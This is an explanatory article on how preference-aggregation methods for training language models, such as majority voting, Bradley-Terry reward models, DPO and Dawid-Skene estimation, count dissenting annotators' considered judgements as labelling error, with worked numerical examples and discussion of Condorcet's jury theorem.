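# Annotator noise models that treat minority preference judgements as labelling error

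## What is an annotator noise model?

An annotator noise model describes statistically how people's labels come to differ from a label presumed to be correct. Statisticians developed the idea for medical records in the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to the human preferences used to train language models. Here, an annotator is a person who compares two responses to a prompt and says which is better, and a preference label records that choice.

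Annotators often disagree. Some disagreement comes from errors, which are labels that the annotator would withdraw on checking or that fail a standard the task sets. Slips, such as misclicks or lapses of attention, are occasional random errors. Other disagreement is dissent, a considered judgement that differs from the majority's because the annotator values something different. Errors and dissent are harder to tell apart than these definitions suggest. The usual noise model has no category for dissent, so it counts a dissenter's label as an error.

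### How developers train a model on comparisons

The best-known recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as having three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now only one part of post-training (the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text). Lambert places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF still dominates the part concerned with style and with preferences that are hard to write down, where reasonable people are likely to differ.

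*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic source on how preference judgements are collected. It describes the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a test batch. Each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI gave most comparisons to only one contractor, so for most pairs nobody knows whether another contractor would have chosen differently.

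A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. To fit it, developers need a rule that links numbers to choices, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(w) for the score of the chosen response and r(l) for the score of the rejected one. The model puts the probability of that choice at

σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference r(w) − r(l) is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means that the two responses are equally likely to be chosen, and a gap of 2 means that the higher-scoring response is chosen about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(w) − r(l)) over the data. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty, scaled by a constant β, that keeps it close to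 the model it started from.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result about the penalised objective. If π₀ is the starting model and r the reward, the best attainable model π gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). One can turn this around and solve for the reward:

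r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the language model's own probabilities:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ), averaged over the data.

The expression inside σ is again the reward gap, now calculated from how much training changed the language model's probabilities of w and l. Suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of w and halved that of l. The gap is then log 4, and the implied chance that an annotator picks w is 80%.

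Rafailov and colleagues also worked out how strongly each label affects the model during training. A label's weight is proportional to the probability that the model currently assigns to the opposite choice. At the 80% point, one more label for w has a weight of 0.2, while a label for l has a weight of 0.8. Labels that contradict what the model has learned so far therefore change it the most. If such a label is a misclick, it does real harm, which partly explains why people who train models worry about noise.

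### Why several labels become one

Both routes use a prompt, a winner and a loser. When three or four people have judged a pair, the most common approach is to merge their judgements into one label. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, observe that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per example or combine several annotators' judgements into a consensus label. MultiPref has four annotations for every pair, and its official labels come from a majority vote. *ResponseRank* (2025) tests reward models against those labels, but trains them on one annotation picked at random from the four, to imitate ordinary RLHF data.

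There is a good argument for merging labels by majority vote. If everyone would agree on a pair after a careful look, but each annotator independently makes a mistake 5% of the time, the majority of three labels is wrong only 0.7% of the time. Merging is therefore an easy and legitimate way for a developer to get cleaner training data.

The argument depends entirely on the premise that everyone would agree after a careful look, and actual merging procedures do not check it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's procedure for a dataset of more than 40,000 pairs. Three to five annotators score each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers keep the three scores that lie closest together, discard the others as outliers, and average those three. Suppose five annotators give −2, −2, −1,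 +2 and +3. The rule keeps the first three scores and records −2, so the final label does not show that two people thought the second response clearly better.

Wang and colleagues drop a pair from the dataset if even its three closest scores are more than two points apart. They reason that such a spread suggests the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. The filter therefore treats dissent over a subjective task the same way as annotator error. It also partly explains the dataset's high agreement score (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), as Wang and colleagues acknowledge when they list the removal of outliers and high-disagreement pairs among the causes.

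Developers can instead keep the proportions of the votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) turns the votes on each pair into a soft label, the share of annotators who prefer the winning response, with a tie counting as half a vote for each side. A three-to-one split becomes 0.75, whereas a majority vote would record only a win.

### The three parts of a noise model

Noise models were developed to improve on majority voting, which treats every annotator alike even when some are more careful than others. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records when the "true" response is unknown.

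In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of how language researchers handle disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) write the general form of an annotator noise model as p(y | z, a), the probability that an annotator records label y given the item's hidden correct label z and parameters a that describe the annotator. The formula contains two of the three parts of a noise model, and the third is the procedure for fitting it.

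In an annotator noise model, each item is presumed to have exactly one correct label, z, which no one observes. For a pair of responses P and Q, z is either "P is better" or "Q is better".

The model also includes a rule for how recorded labels depart from z. The simplest rule gives every annotator the same flip rate, the assumed probability that a recorded preference is the reverse of the true one. A more detailed rule gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often they record each label given the correct one. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these methods, treats every off-diagonal entry as the probability of a mistake.

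Last, the model needs a method for inferring both the correct labels and how often annotators depart from them, using only the recorded labels. Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the probable correct labels from the current error rates and estimating the error rates from those probable labels. This procedure gives each annotator a reliability, which is the estimated probability that their label matches the one the model infers to be correct. This is not quite the same as the probability that they are right.

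Even majority voting is a simple annotator noise model. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that it implicitly assumes annotators are independent and equally reliable, so it contains an unstated rule for how their labels depart from the true one.

For many tasks, it is reasonable to assume that each item has one correct label. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process video and sound, uses Dawid-Skene estimation to merge votes on whether a given label is present in a clip's audio or its images. Whether a dog barks in a clip is a matter of fact, and the benchmark also has a trusted subset with known labels, which anchors the estimates. Preference data seldom include such a subset, and many preference questions are not factual in this way. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that a well-defined, objective truth does not always exist, and mention medical diagnosis, sentiment and art.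 The model can still be fitted when there is no such truth. Because it assumes that every pair has a correct label, it returns one for each pair and counts any disagreement with that label towards the annotators' error rates.

### Two worlds with the same totals

For example, many annotators might compare two replies, P and Q, to someone who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation (the prompt is Lambert's). P is warm and sympathetic, and Q is blunt and brief. There are two different ways the annotators' labels could have arisen.

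In the split world, 80% of annotators prefer P and 20% prefer Q. This is a contested pair, meaning that groups of annotators hold opposite considered preferences. Every annotator mistakenly picks the option they don't prefer 5% of the time, so P wins 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of the comparisons.

In the noise world, everyone prefers P, but the annotators are tired or rushed and slip 23% of the time. P again wins 77%.

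| Per 1,000 comparisons | Split world | Noise world |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for P | 770 | 770 |
| Labels for Q | 230 | 230 |
| Labels for Q that are dissent | 190 | 0 |
| Labels for Q that are slips | 40 | 230 |
| Labels for P that are slips | 10 | 0 |

No one can tell from the totals alone which world produced them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that this kind of ambiguity remains in anonymous data however many labels one collects. The numbers in the example are plausible, since two annotators drawn at random would agree on this pair about 65% of the time in either world, somewhat less than the 73% average among InstructGPT's contractors.

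A developer should clean up the 230 labels for Q only in the noise world, where each one misreports what the annotator wanted. In the split world, the same clean-up would remove 190 honest answers along with 40 slips.

Better measurement alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF rests on an implicit measurement model in which people have preferences over responses, the task captures those preferences, and aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. They consider this model reasonable, and disagreement mostly random error, when annotators share an understanding of what they are evaluating, hold stable attitudes and face a valid interface. But the annotators in the split world can meet all these conditions, and a fifth of them will still prefer the blunt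 reply because they care more about brevity than sympathy. Ghafouri and colleagues allow for genuine differences in preference elsewhere in the paper, but their list of conditions leaves out the one that matters here, which is that annotators want the same thing.

Later sections apply each method to these two worlds.

### What can happen to a dissenting label

A method that presumes P to be correct can do several things with any one of the 190 considered labels for Q in the split world. Calling them all "noise" makes them easy to confuse.

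A noise model can give a label less weight. Weighted majority voting does this by multiplying each annotator's vote by a number representing their accuracy. *VGGSounder* cites this feature as a reason for using Dawid-Skene estimation, which stops systematically unreliable annotators from counting equally with the rest. Discarding an outlier, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero.

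A noise model can also count a label as evidence for the opposite answer. This follows from the Dawid-Skene formula that Ibrahim and colleagues give. If an annotator has reliability ρ and errs equally often in both directions, their vote for Q shifts the log-odds towards Q by log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). The shift is about 2.9 at a reliability of 0.95 and zero at 0.5. At 0.2 it is about −1.4, so the vote for Q becomes evidence for P. This recovers the intended answer when an annotator has misread the scale and consistently presses the wrong button, but it records the opposite of their opinion when they meant Q.

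A method can also count a minority label in full but treat it as randomness. A Bradley-Terry reward model has no weights for individual annotators, and every label for Q narrows the reward gap. But the gap is a single number for the pair, and a narrow gap looks like a mild preference for P that everyone shares. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states the usual assumption behind reward models, which is that the probability describes the preference of the whole population and each label is one random draw from it. Under that assumption, 77% can mean that people differ, but the fitted score is the same whether they do or not. A soft label of 0.77 is limited in the same way, because it records the size of the minority on this pair but not whether the same people are in the minority on the next one.

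## When is a dissenting preference a mistake?

Some annotators who choose the blunt reply Q prefer it, some meant to click P, and some misunderstood the question. The table applies the two tests for an error to seven common sources of minority labels. The first test is whether the annotator withdraws the label after checking it, and the second is whether the label fails the task's own standard.

| Source of the label | Same label if asked again? | Withdrawn on checking? | Verdict |
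|---|---|---|---|
| Misclick | Rarely | Yes | Slip |
| Careless clicking | Sometimes | Yes, if the annotator then reads the responses | Error |
| Misread prompt | Sometimes | Yes, on rereading | Error |
| Guideline understood differently | Yes | If the guideline settles the point | Error if it does, otherwise open |
| False belief about the facts | Yes | Yes, if the evidence persuades the annotator | Error |
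| Different taste | Mostly | No | Dissent |
| Different principle | Yes | No | Dissent, though it may also break the task's rules |

The obvious way to look for mistakes is to show an annotator the same pair twice. This finds most misclicks, but it misses mistakes caused by a misunderstood guideline or a false belief, because the annotator gives the same label both times.

### Careless, confused and misinformed annotators

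Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe an annotator who gave scores of 47 and 1 out of 100 to the same reply, which merely repeated the user's prompt. They suspect that the annotator had not read carefully when giving the 47. Careless annotators can also be consistent. Someone who always clicks the response on the left will give the same label whenever the pair is shown again in the same order.

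Misreadings are hard to identify from votes alone. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators judge whether each social media post is hateful, offensive or neither. A two-to-one split could mean that the dissenting annotator sets a different threshold for hate, or that they misread the post. The study has only the three votes, which are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

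The guideline case is harder because the annotator is not being careless. Suppose the instructions ask which reply to the panicking speaker is more helpful. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. An annotator who reads it as "actionable" picks Q deliberately and will consistently pick similar replies, so consistency checks cannot catch the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that such annotators are measuring different things under one name, and that the solution is a better instruction rather than a model tailored to each annotator.

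A dissenting label seems to be a mistake when the guideline defines "helpful" and the annotator missed the definition, since the label then fails the task's own standard. The case for calling it a mistake is weaker when the guideline leaves the word undefined, because the label breaks no stated standard and the annotator's reading may itself express a value. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "actionable", for example, may do so because they think advice ought to be actionable. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves say that annotators weigh the trade-offs within such words according to their values, so an open guideline can make a difference of values look like a difference of interpretation.

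A false belief gives a clearer example of a sincere mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common sources of error in preference data. For example, an annotator might prefer a response recommending antibiotics for a cold because they believe antibiotics cure colds. This annotator is attentive, would make the same choice next week, and wants sound medical advice, as the majority does. They would presumably withdraw the label after seeing the evidence. The label is therefore an error by the definitions used here, although nothing in the annotator's behaviour distinguishes it from dissent.

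A majority vote does not settle such cases either. If most annotators share the mistaken belief about antibiotics, the majority label is wrong, and a noise model will treat the better-informed minority's labels as errors.

Some labels that look like factual mistakes reflect a different reading of the question. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. An annotator who prefers "1963" may know this and be thinking of a different event from the majority.

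### Taste, principle and indifference

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard example of a difference in taste, in which one user likes a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. Neither user has overlooked a fact, and rereading the responses would not change either person's mind.

Differences of principle are just as hard to check, but they more often conflict with the developer's rules. Say a user asks for a joke about a religious leader. One annotator thinks the model should refuse out of respect for believers, and another thinks that refusing treats an adult like a child. If the developer's policy says that the model should write the joke, the annotator who votes for refusal has failed the task's standard, but has also given a considered judgement based on different values. The label fits the definitions of both error and dissent, so the developer can classify it only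 by deciding what the data are for. It is wrong if the labels are meant to teach the policy, but it is what the developer asked for if they are meant to show what people think a model should do.

Indifference fits neither definition. Xu and colleagues treat a tie as a legitimate report that two options are equally good or cannot be ranked. If the interface has no tie button, indifferent annotators have to pick a response, and about half of their picks will be the less popular one. Annotators who have no opinion but answer anyway are a separate problem.

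To avoid forced choices, Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three participants per prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. Chua and colleagues take this as evidence that picking a single winner discards answers that are valid from another cultural or practical point of view.

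The 79% figure is weaker evidence for that than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The claim about points of view therefore rests on the participants' written explanations, not on the count. But the study does illustrate that a response can lose a forced choice even when nobody thinks it is bad.

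### Condorcet's argument for the majority

If so many minority labels are honest, why would anyone treat being in the minority as evidence of error? The answer goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher, argued that majority rule is the method most likely to find the best option. His argument has three premises:

- One of the two options really is better, whatever the voters think.
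- Each voter is more likely to pick the better option than the worse one.
- The voters make their mistakes independently of each other.

Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, works through an example. A hundred people choose between a and b, each of them is right 60% of the time, and the vote is 55 to 45 for a. If a is better, 55 people were right and 45 were wrong. If b is better, it is the other way round. The ratio between the probabilities of seeing this vote in the two cases is

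(0.6^55 × 0.4^45) / (0.6^45 × 0.4^55) = (0.6/0.4)^10 ≈ 58.

If one of two answers, a and b, is better, and each judge independently has a 60% chance of picking it, then a 55–45 vote for a is about 58 times more likely if a is better than if b is. Maximum-likelihood estimation therefore selects a, because it chooses the answer that makes the observed votes most probable. Under these assumptions, even a narrow majority of mediocre judges is strong evidence, and the 45 people who chose b were probably mistaken.

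Young also shows how to weight votes when some voters have better judgement. Suppose two members of a central bank's committee have been right about inflation 90% of the time and the other three 60% of the time. The best rule weights each member by the log-odds of being right, as Dawid-Skene estimation does with reliability, so each of the two better forecasters gets about 5.4 times the weight of a weaker one. The committee's forecasts can be checked against later inflation figures, but preference datasets usually lack such a check, so an annotator's reliability is normally estimated by comparison with other annotators.

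Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, ask which voting rules can be justified as maximum-likelihood estimators of a correct outcome. They assume that votes are independent given the correct outcome and that every voter follows the same error pattern. Under those assumptions, some familiar rules are maximum-likelihood estimators for some noise model and others are not. Without independence, every rule qualifies, because one can construct a noise model that gives probability zero to all the vote patterns that would make the rule choose the wrong outcome. The existence of a noise model that justifies a method is therefore not a reason to use the method unless the model's assumptions are plausible for the people and the question at hand.

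The argument needs amending when annotators rank several responses instead of comparing two. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, notes that the option which beats every rival by a majority is not always the one most likely to be best. Borda's rule, which gives an option one point for each rival ranked below it, is sometimes a better guide to which option is best.

Young mentions in passing the restriction that matters most for judging dissent, which is that the argument applies when people agree about the objective and disagree about the best means of achieving it. In the split world the annotators disagree about the objective, and the calculation does not detect this. If we assume, as in Young's example, that each annotator is right 60% of the time, then 100 labels divided 77 to 23 have a margin of 54 votes and give odds of (0.6/0.4)^54, or more than three billion to one, in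 favour of P. More labels in the same proportion would raise the odds further, although there is no fact for the annotators to be right about.

### Which questions satisfy the premises?

The argument for treating dissent as error is strongest for factual accuracy. Whether antibiotics cure colds does not depend on how annotators vote, and annotators who can check a claim will probably do better than chance on most claims.

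The assumption that annotators err independently is a bigger worry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* stresses that people who decide separately can still make correlated mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and working conditions. Annotators share a guideline, an interface and, above all, the two responses they are comparing. Taking the majority of three labels cuts a 5% error rate to 0.7% only if the errors are independent. If the errors all come from fluent false answers that fool every annotator, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time.

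According to the encyclopedia entry, the argument usually still fails when each kind of pair is considered separately to hold the shared influences fixed. Annotators may be right more often than wrong across all pairs, but wrong more often than right on pairs with a persuasive false answer. If each annotator spots the falsehood on such pairs 40% of the time, a majority of three gets the answer right 35% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time, so extra annotators make the result worse. A more cautious version of the theorem assumes only that people are competent more often than not across different circumstances. It still implies that larger groups do better, but not that they become infallible.

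Whether a dissenting judgement of **helpfulness** can be a mistake depends on what the annotator has to judge. If the task is to predict which reply would calm this speaker before tomorrow's presentation, there is a correct answer, even if nobody ever learns it. The annotators then share a goal and disagree about how to achieve it, as Condorcet's argument requires. If the task is to say which reply they would rather receive themselves, the annotators who pick Q are reporting their own preferences, on which they are the best authority. Many instructions ask only which response is better, which leaves the task ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same ambiguity in presidential elections, where voters may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences.

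**Style** has no correct answer, at least when annotators report their own taste. A developer may reasonably want to know which style most users prefer, but then the annotators are like respondents in a poll, and the 23% in the minority have not answered incorrectly. The respondents do need to resemble the users, though. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers, which makes them a poor sample of users.

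**Moral acceptability** is the most disputed case. The noise model may not need objective moral truth, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that jury theorems can rely on a moral standard that a society has constructed for itself, provided the standard exists before the vote. Similarly, a developer's written policy can make labels about refusals correct or incorrect relative to that policy. Writing a policy down doesn't make it right, though, and an annotator who rejects it isn't confused.

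Even if there are moral facts, the other premises are open to doubt. We cannot check moral judgement against a later event, as we can check a forecast against the actual inflation figure, and annotators with the same upbringing may share the same blind spots. The existence of a right answer therefore does not show that the majority has found it.

### Rival readings of a label

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, separate an objective reading of labels from a subjective one. On the objective reading, the item has a true label and disagreement among raters is noise, as when radiologists look for a tumour. On the subjective reading, disagreement reflects valid differences in judgement, as when people rate jokes. They think some tasks allow either reading. A platform might hold that its policy determines whether a post is "dehumanizing", so disagreement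 shows only that the post is hard to judge. Or it might hold that a post is somewhat dehumanizing if 60% of raters call it dehumanizing and very dehumanizing if 90% do.

The choice changes how well a model appears to perform. A reward model that prefers P to Q scores 100% on this pair if the test label is the majority vote. It scores 77% if it is scored against each annotator separately and the results are averaged, as Resnick and colleagues recommend for subjective tasks. They also warn that on the objective reading, when a true label exists but is unknown, no panel size guarantees that two classifiers will be ranked as the true labels would rank them. A panel of three can reverse a ranking that a single rater gets right.

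Resnick and colleagues define label noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and the rater's own internal judgement. That covers misclicks and inattention, but not the label given by the person who sincerely believes in antibiotics for colds. Under the definition used here, that label is an error because it would not survive checking, so a developer who collects only sincere labels will still collect mistakes.

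Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, make a related objection to the view that every label in a subjective task is equally valid, because people get tired and misunderstand instructions in those tasks too. Kraus and Kroll instead place tasks on a spectrum. At one end are tasks with observable answers, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, where disagreement is a mistake to be fixed. In the middle are tasks that guidelines can define well but that still leave room for reasonable disagreement. At the other end are tasks that require people to draw on their own background and beliefs, such as identifying sexist language, and there Kraus and Kroll want to keep the disagreement.

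They also retell a story about the danger of pursuing agreement for its own sake. Researchers at UCLA wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television, and their coders achieved high agreement. But the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

The spectrum is more plausible than either extreme, but it classifies whole tasks, and a single comparison of two responses often belongs at several points on it. If Q were blunt and also got a fact about stage fright wrong, an annotator could prefer P for its accuracy, its warmth, or both. A developer who knew only that the task was "subjective" would not know how to treat a label for Q.

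Xu and colleagues go furthest in defending disagreement. They use the term "human label variation" for legitimate disagreement among annotators. They say language researchers first treated this variation as noise to remove, and later as a signal that could improve model performance. They want a third stage, in which variation is an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). They argue that developers should preserve it because it embodies the plurality of human values, even where this takes more money and computing.

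Xu and colleagues count a label as an error if the annotator gave it for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness, a misunderstood instruction or a faulty interface, regardless of how rare the label is. They cite a test in which 100 people judged whether one sentence about technological advances implied another about electronics. Eighty-two said that it did, 17 were neutral and one saw a contradiction. Much of the disagreement came from how people related "electronics" to "technological advances". The single vote for contradiction may have been a misclick, but its rarity is not enough to show that it was.

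Valuing legitimate variation for its own sake, as Xu and colleagues do, does not help anyone recognise it. They concede that separating it from error remains hard, and that annotators' explanations help but do not fully solve the problem. However, anyone who accepts their view needs a reason to think a particular label is an error before removing it, whereas someone who sees variation only as a means to better performance can discard it whenever accuracy fails to improve.

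### A single model still has to answer

A practical developer may reply that none of this matters much, because the deployed model has to send the panicking speaker some response. If it sends P, the people who wanted Q don't get it, whether or not we call them mistaken.

Xu and colleagues accept that a single decision is sometimes unavoidable and compare the situation to a divided court. The judges issue one binding ruling by majority vote, and the court publishes the dissenting opinions. Nobody concludes that the dissenting judges misread the law, and their votes count in full in the next case. By contrast, a noise model that lowers an annotator's estimated reliability after each minority label gives that person's judgements on other questions less weight.

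A language model also has less need to choose than a court does. If a user asks when Malaysia became independent, the model can give both dates and explain them in two sentences. It can't be both warm and blunt in the same reply, but it can ask which the user prefers.

When the developer does have to choose between conflicting preferences, it needs a reason for following the majority that does not depend on the minority being wrong. Conitzer and Sandholm describe an alternative view of voting, in which people's preferences are their own and voting should find a compromise that maximises their combined welfare. Young observes that this approach and Condorcet's lead to the same method under suitable conditions, so a developer might keep majority voting but stop describing outvoted annotators as unreliable.

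But welfare depends on how much people care, which Condorcet's argument does not take into account. Suppose 80 people would each be one unit better off with P, while 20 would each be five units better off with Q. Q then produces the greater total gain, 100 units against 80, despite losing the vote by four to one. Strengths of preference are difficult to compare across people, and a bare choice between two responses does not record them.

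## Why does Dawid-Skene estimation rate dissenters as unreliable?

Dawid and Skene introduced a method for estimating error rates from the labels alone. One of their examples used five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. An anaesthetist who overrates a frail patient's fitness can do serious harm, so a hospital has good reason to find out who makes such mistakes. But it often has no gold standard, an error-free check to compare the ratings against. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) cites a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard.

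Even among anaesthetists, some of the disagreement may not have been error. In *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*, Wilson, Williams and colleagues (1980) asked ten anaesthetists to judge data from 200 patients. The team, which included Skene, estimated each patient's "true" fitness by maximum likelihood, found clusters of anaesthetists who agreed well with each other, and measured each one's departure from the consensus on a scale from optimism to pessimism. A pessimist might be misjudging patients, or might accept less risk on their behalf. Walter and Irwig warn more generally that observers who agree least with the majority are not necessarily less accurate, since they may be using different criteria.

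### Fitting the model without an answer key

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the model in modern notation. It has two sets of unknown numbers. One is π(k), the share of items whose correct label is k. The other is θⱼ(k, l), the probability that annotator j records l when the correct label is k. The θ values for one annotator make up that annotator's confusion matrix. For two responses P and Q, it might look like this:

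| Correct label | Chance of recording P | Chance of recording Q |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Write yⱼ for the label that annotator j gives to a particular item. The probability of all the labels on that item is

Σₖ π(k) × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yⱼ),

where Σ adds over the possible correct labels and Π multiplies over the annotators. The sum is there because nobody observed the correct label, so the model has to allow for each possibility. Multiplying this expression over all the items gives the likelihood of the dataset, and fitting the model means finding the values of π and θ that make the likelihood as large as possible.

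Expectation-maximisation estimates the correct labels and the annotators' error rates by alternating two steps, often starting from the majority vote on each item. The expectation step holds the error rates fixed and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each possible label is correct. Suppose three annotators, each with 95% accuracy, record P, P and Q, and that P and Q were equally likely beforehand. If P is correct, the probability of these labels is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0451. If Q is correct, it is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0024. The probability that P is correct is therefore 0.0451 / (0.0451 + 0.0024), or 95%.

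The maximisation step holds those probabilities fixed and recalculates the error rates. It counts how often each annotator recorded each label, splitting uncertain items between the possible answers. For the annotator who chose Q above, it counts 0.95 of an error and 0.05 of a correct answer. It also updates π(k) to the average probability of label k across all items. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". It is still in use, and Toloka, a data-labelling company, documents it as part of its Crowd-Kit software.

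Dawid-Skene estimation rates dissenters as unreliable in its maximisation step, which estimates each annotator's reliability only from how often their labels match the inferred ones. A considered judgement that differs from the inferred label therefore lowers the annotator's estimated reliability by the same amount as a misclick.

### One accuracy per annotator

A confusion matrix for two responses contains two separate accuracies, one for pairs where P is correct and one for pairs where Q is. Shah and Zhou (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, call this the two-coin model. The one-coin model makes the two accuracies equal, so a single number p describes each annotator.

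The one-coin form suits preference data when the interface shows the two responses in random order. The names "P" and "Q" are then arbitrary, so an annotator has no reason to be more accurate when P is better than when Q is. Annotators may still favour a position on the screen. If someone picks the better response 98% of the time when it is on the left and 92% of the time when it is on the right, their accuracy is 95% whether P or Q is better, because the better response is on the left half the time. Someone who always clicks left has an accuracy of 50%. This no longer holds if P always comes from, say, a newer model with a recognisable style, because an annotator could then be biased against that model.

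*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2016) gives both steps of expectation-maximisation for the one-coin case. The maximisation step sets p, the annotator's reliability, to the annotator's average rate of agreement with the inferred labels.

The expectation step yields the weight of each vote. Assume again that P and Q are equally likely in advance. A vote for P has probability p if P is correct and 1 − p if Q is correct, so it multiplies the odds in favour of P by p/(1 − p). A vote for Q divides the odds by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

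log-odds of P = (sum of log(p/(1 − p)) over votes for P) − (sum of log(p/(1 − p)) over votes for Q).

Each vote therefore has a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), using that annotator's p. If all annotators have the same p and it is above 50%, the weights are equal and the formula reduces to majority voting.

The weight grows without limit as p approaches 100%, and an annotator with an estimate of exactly 100% could never be outvoted by annotators with lower estimates. Pullin and colleagues note that expectation-maximisation often produces estimates of exactly 0 or 1, including in the original 1979 paper. Gao and Zhou add that an estimate that reaches either extreme stays there in later rounds, so they keep p slightly away from both.

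### A careful annotator in the minority

Suppose 30% of the pairs in a dataset are contested and everyone prefers the same response on the rest. As in the split world, four fifths of the annotators belong to the majority, and everyone accidentally marks the response they don't prefer on 5% of pairs. The same fifth of annotators is in the minority on every contested pair. Assume for now that the inferred label always matches the response the majority actually prefers.

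A majority annotator agrees with the inferred labels 95% of the time, which gives a weight of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. A minority annotator agrees 95% of the time on the uncontested pairs but only 5% of the time on the contested ones, when a slip happens to produce the majority's answer. Their overall agreement is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68,

and their weight is log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. They are exactly as careful as a majority annotator, and their vote counts for about a quarter as much.

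| Share of pairs contested | Minority annotator's reliability | Weight of their vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 10% | 86% | 1.82 |
| 30% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 32% | −0.75 |
| 100% | 5% | −2.94 |

Once more than half the pairs are contested, Dawid-Skene estimation counts the minority annotator's vote for Q as evidence for P. When every pair is contested, the minority annotator's considered vote for Q supports P as strongly as a majority annotator's vote for P.

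The weight also applies to pairs on which nobody dissents, which should worry a developer who cares only about accuracy. Suppose two minority annotators and one majority annotator compare a true answer with a false one. The minority annotators choose the true answer, and the majority annotator misclicks. The misclick has a weight of 2.94, while the other two votes have a combined weight of 1.51, so the method puts the probability that the false answer is better at about 81%. A majority vote would have chosen the true answer. The minority annotators are right 95% of the time on pairs like this one and deserve full weight, but the method gives them less because of disagreements over something else.

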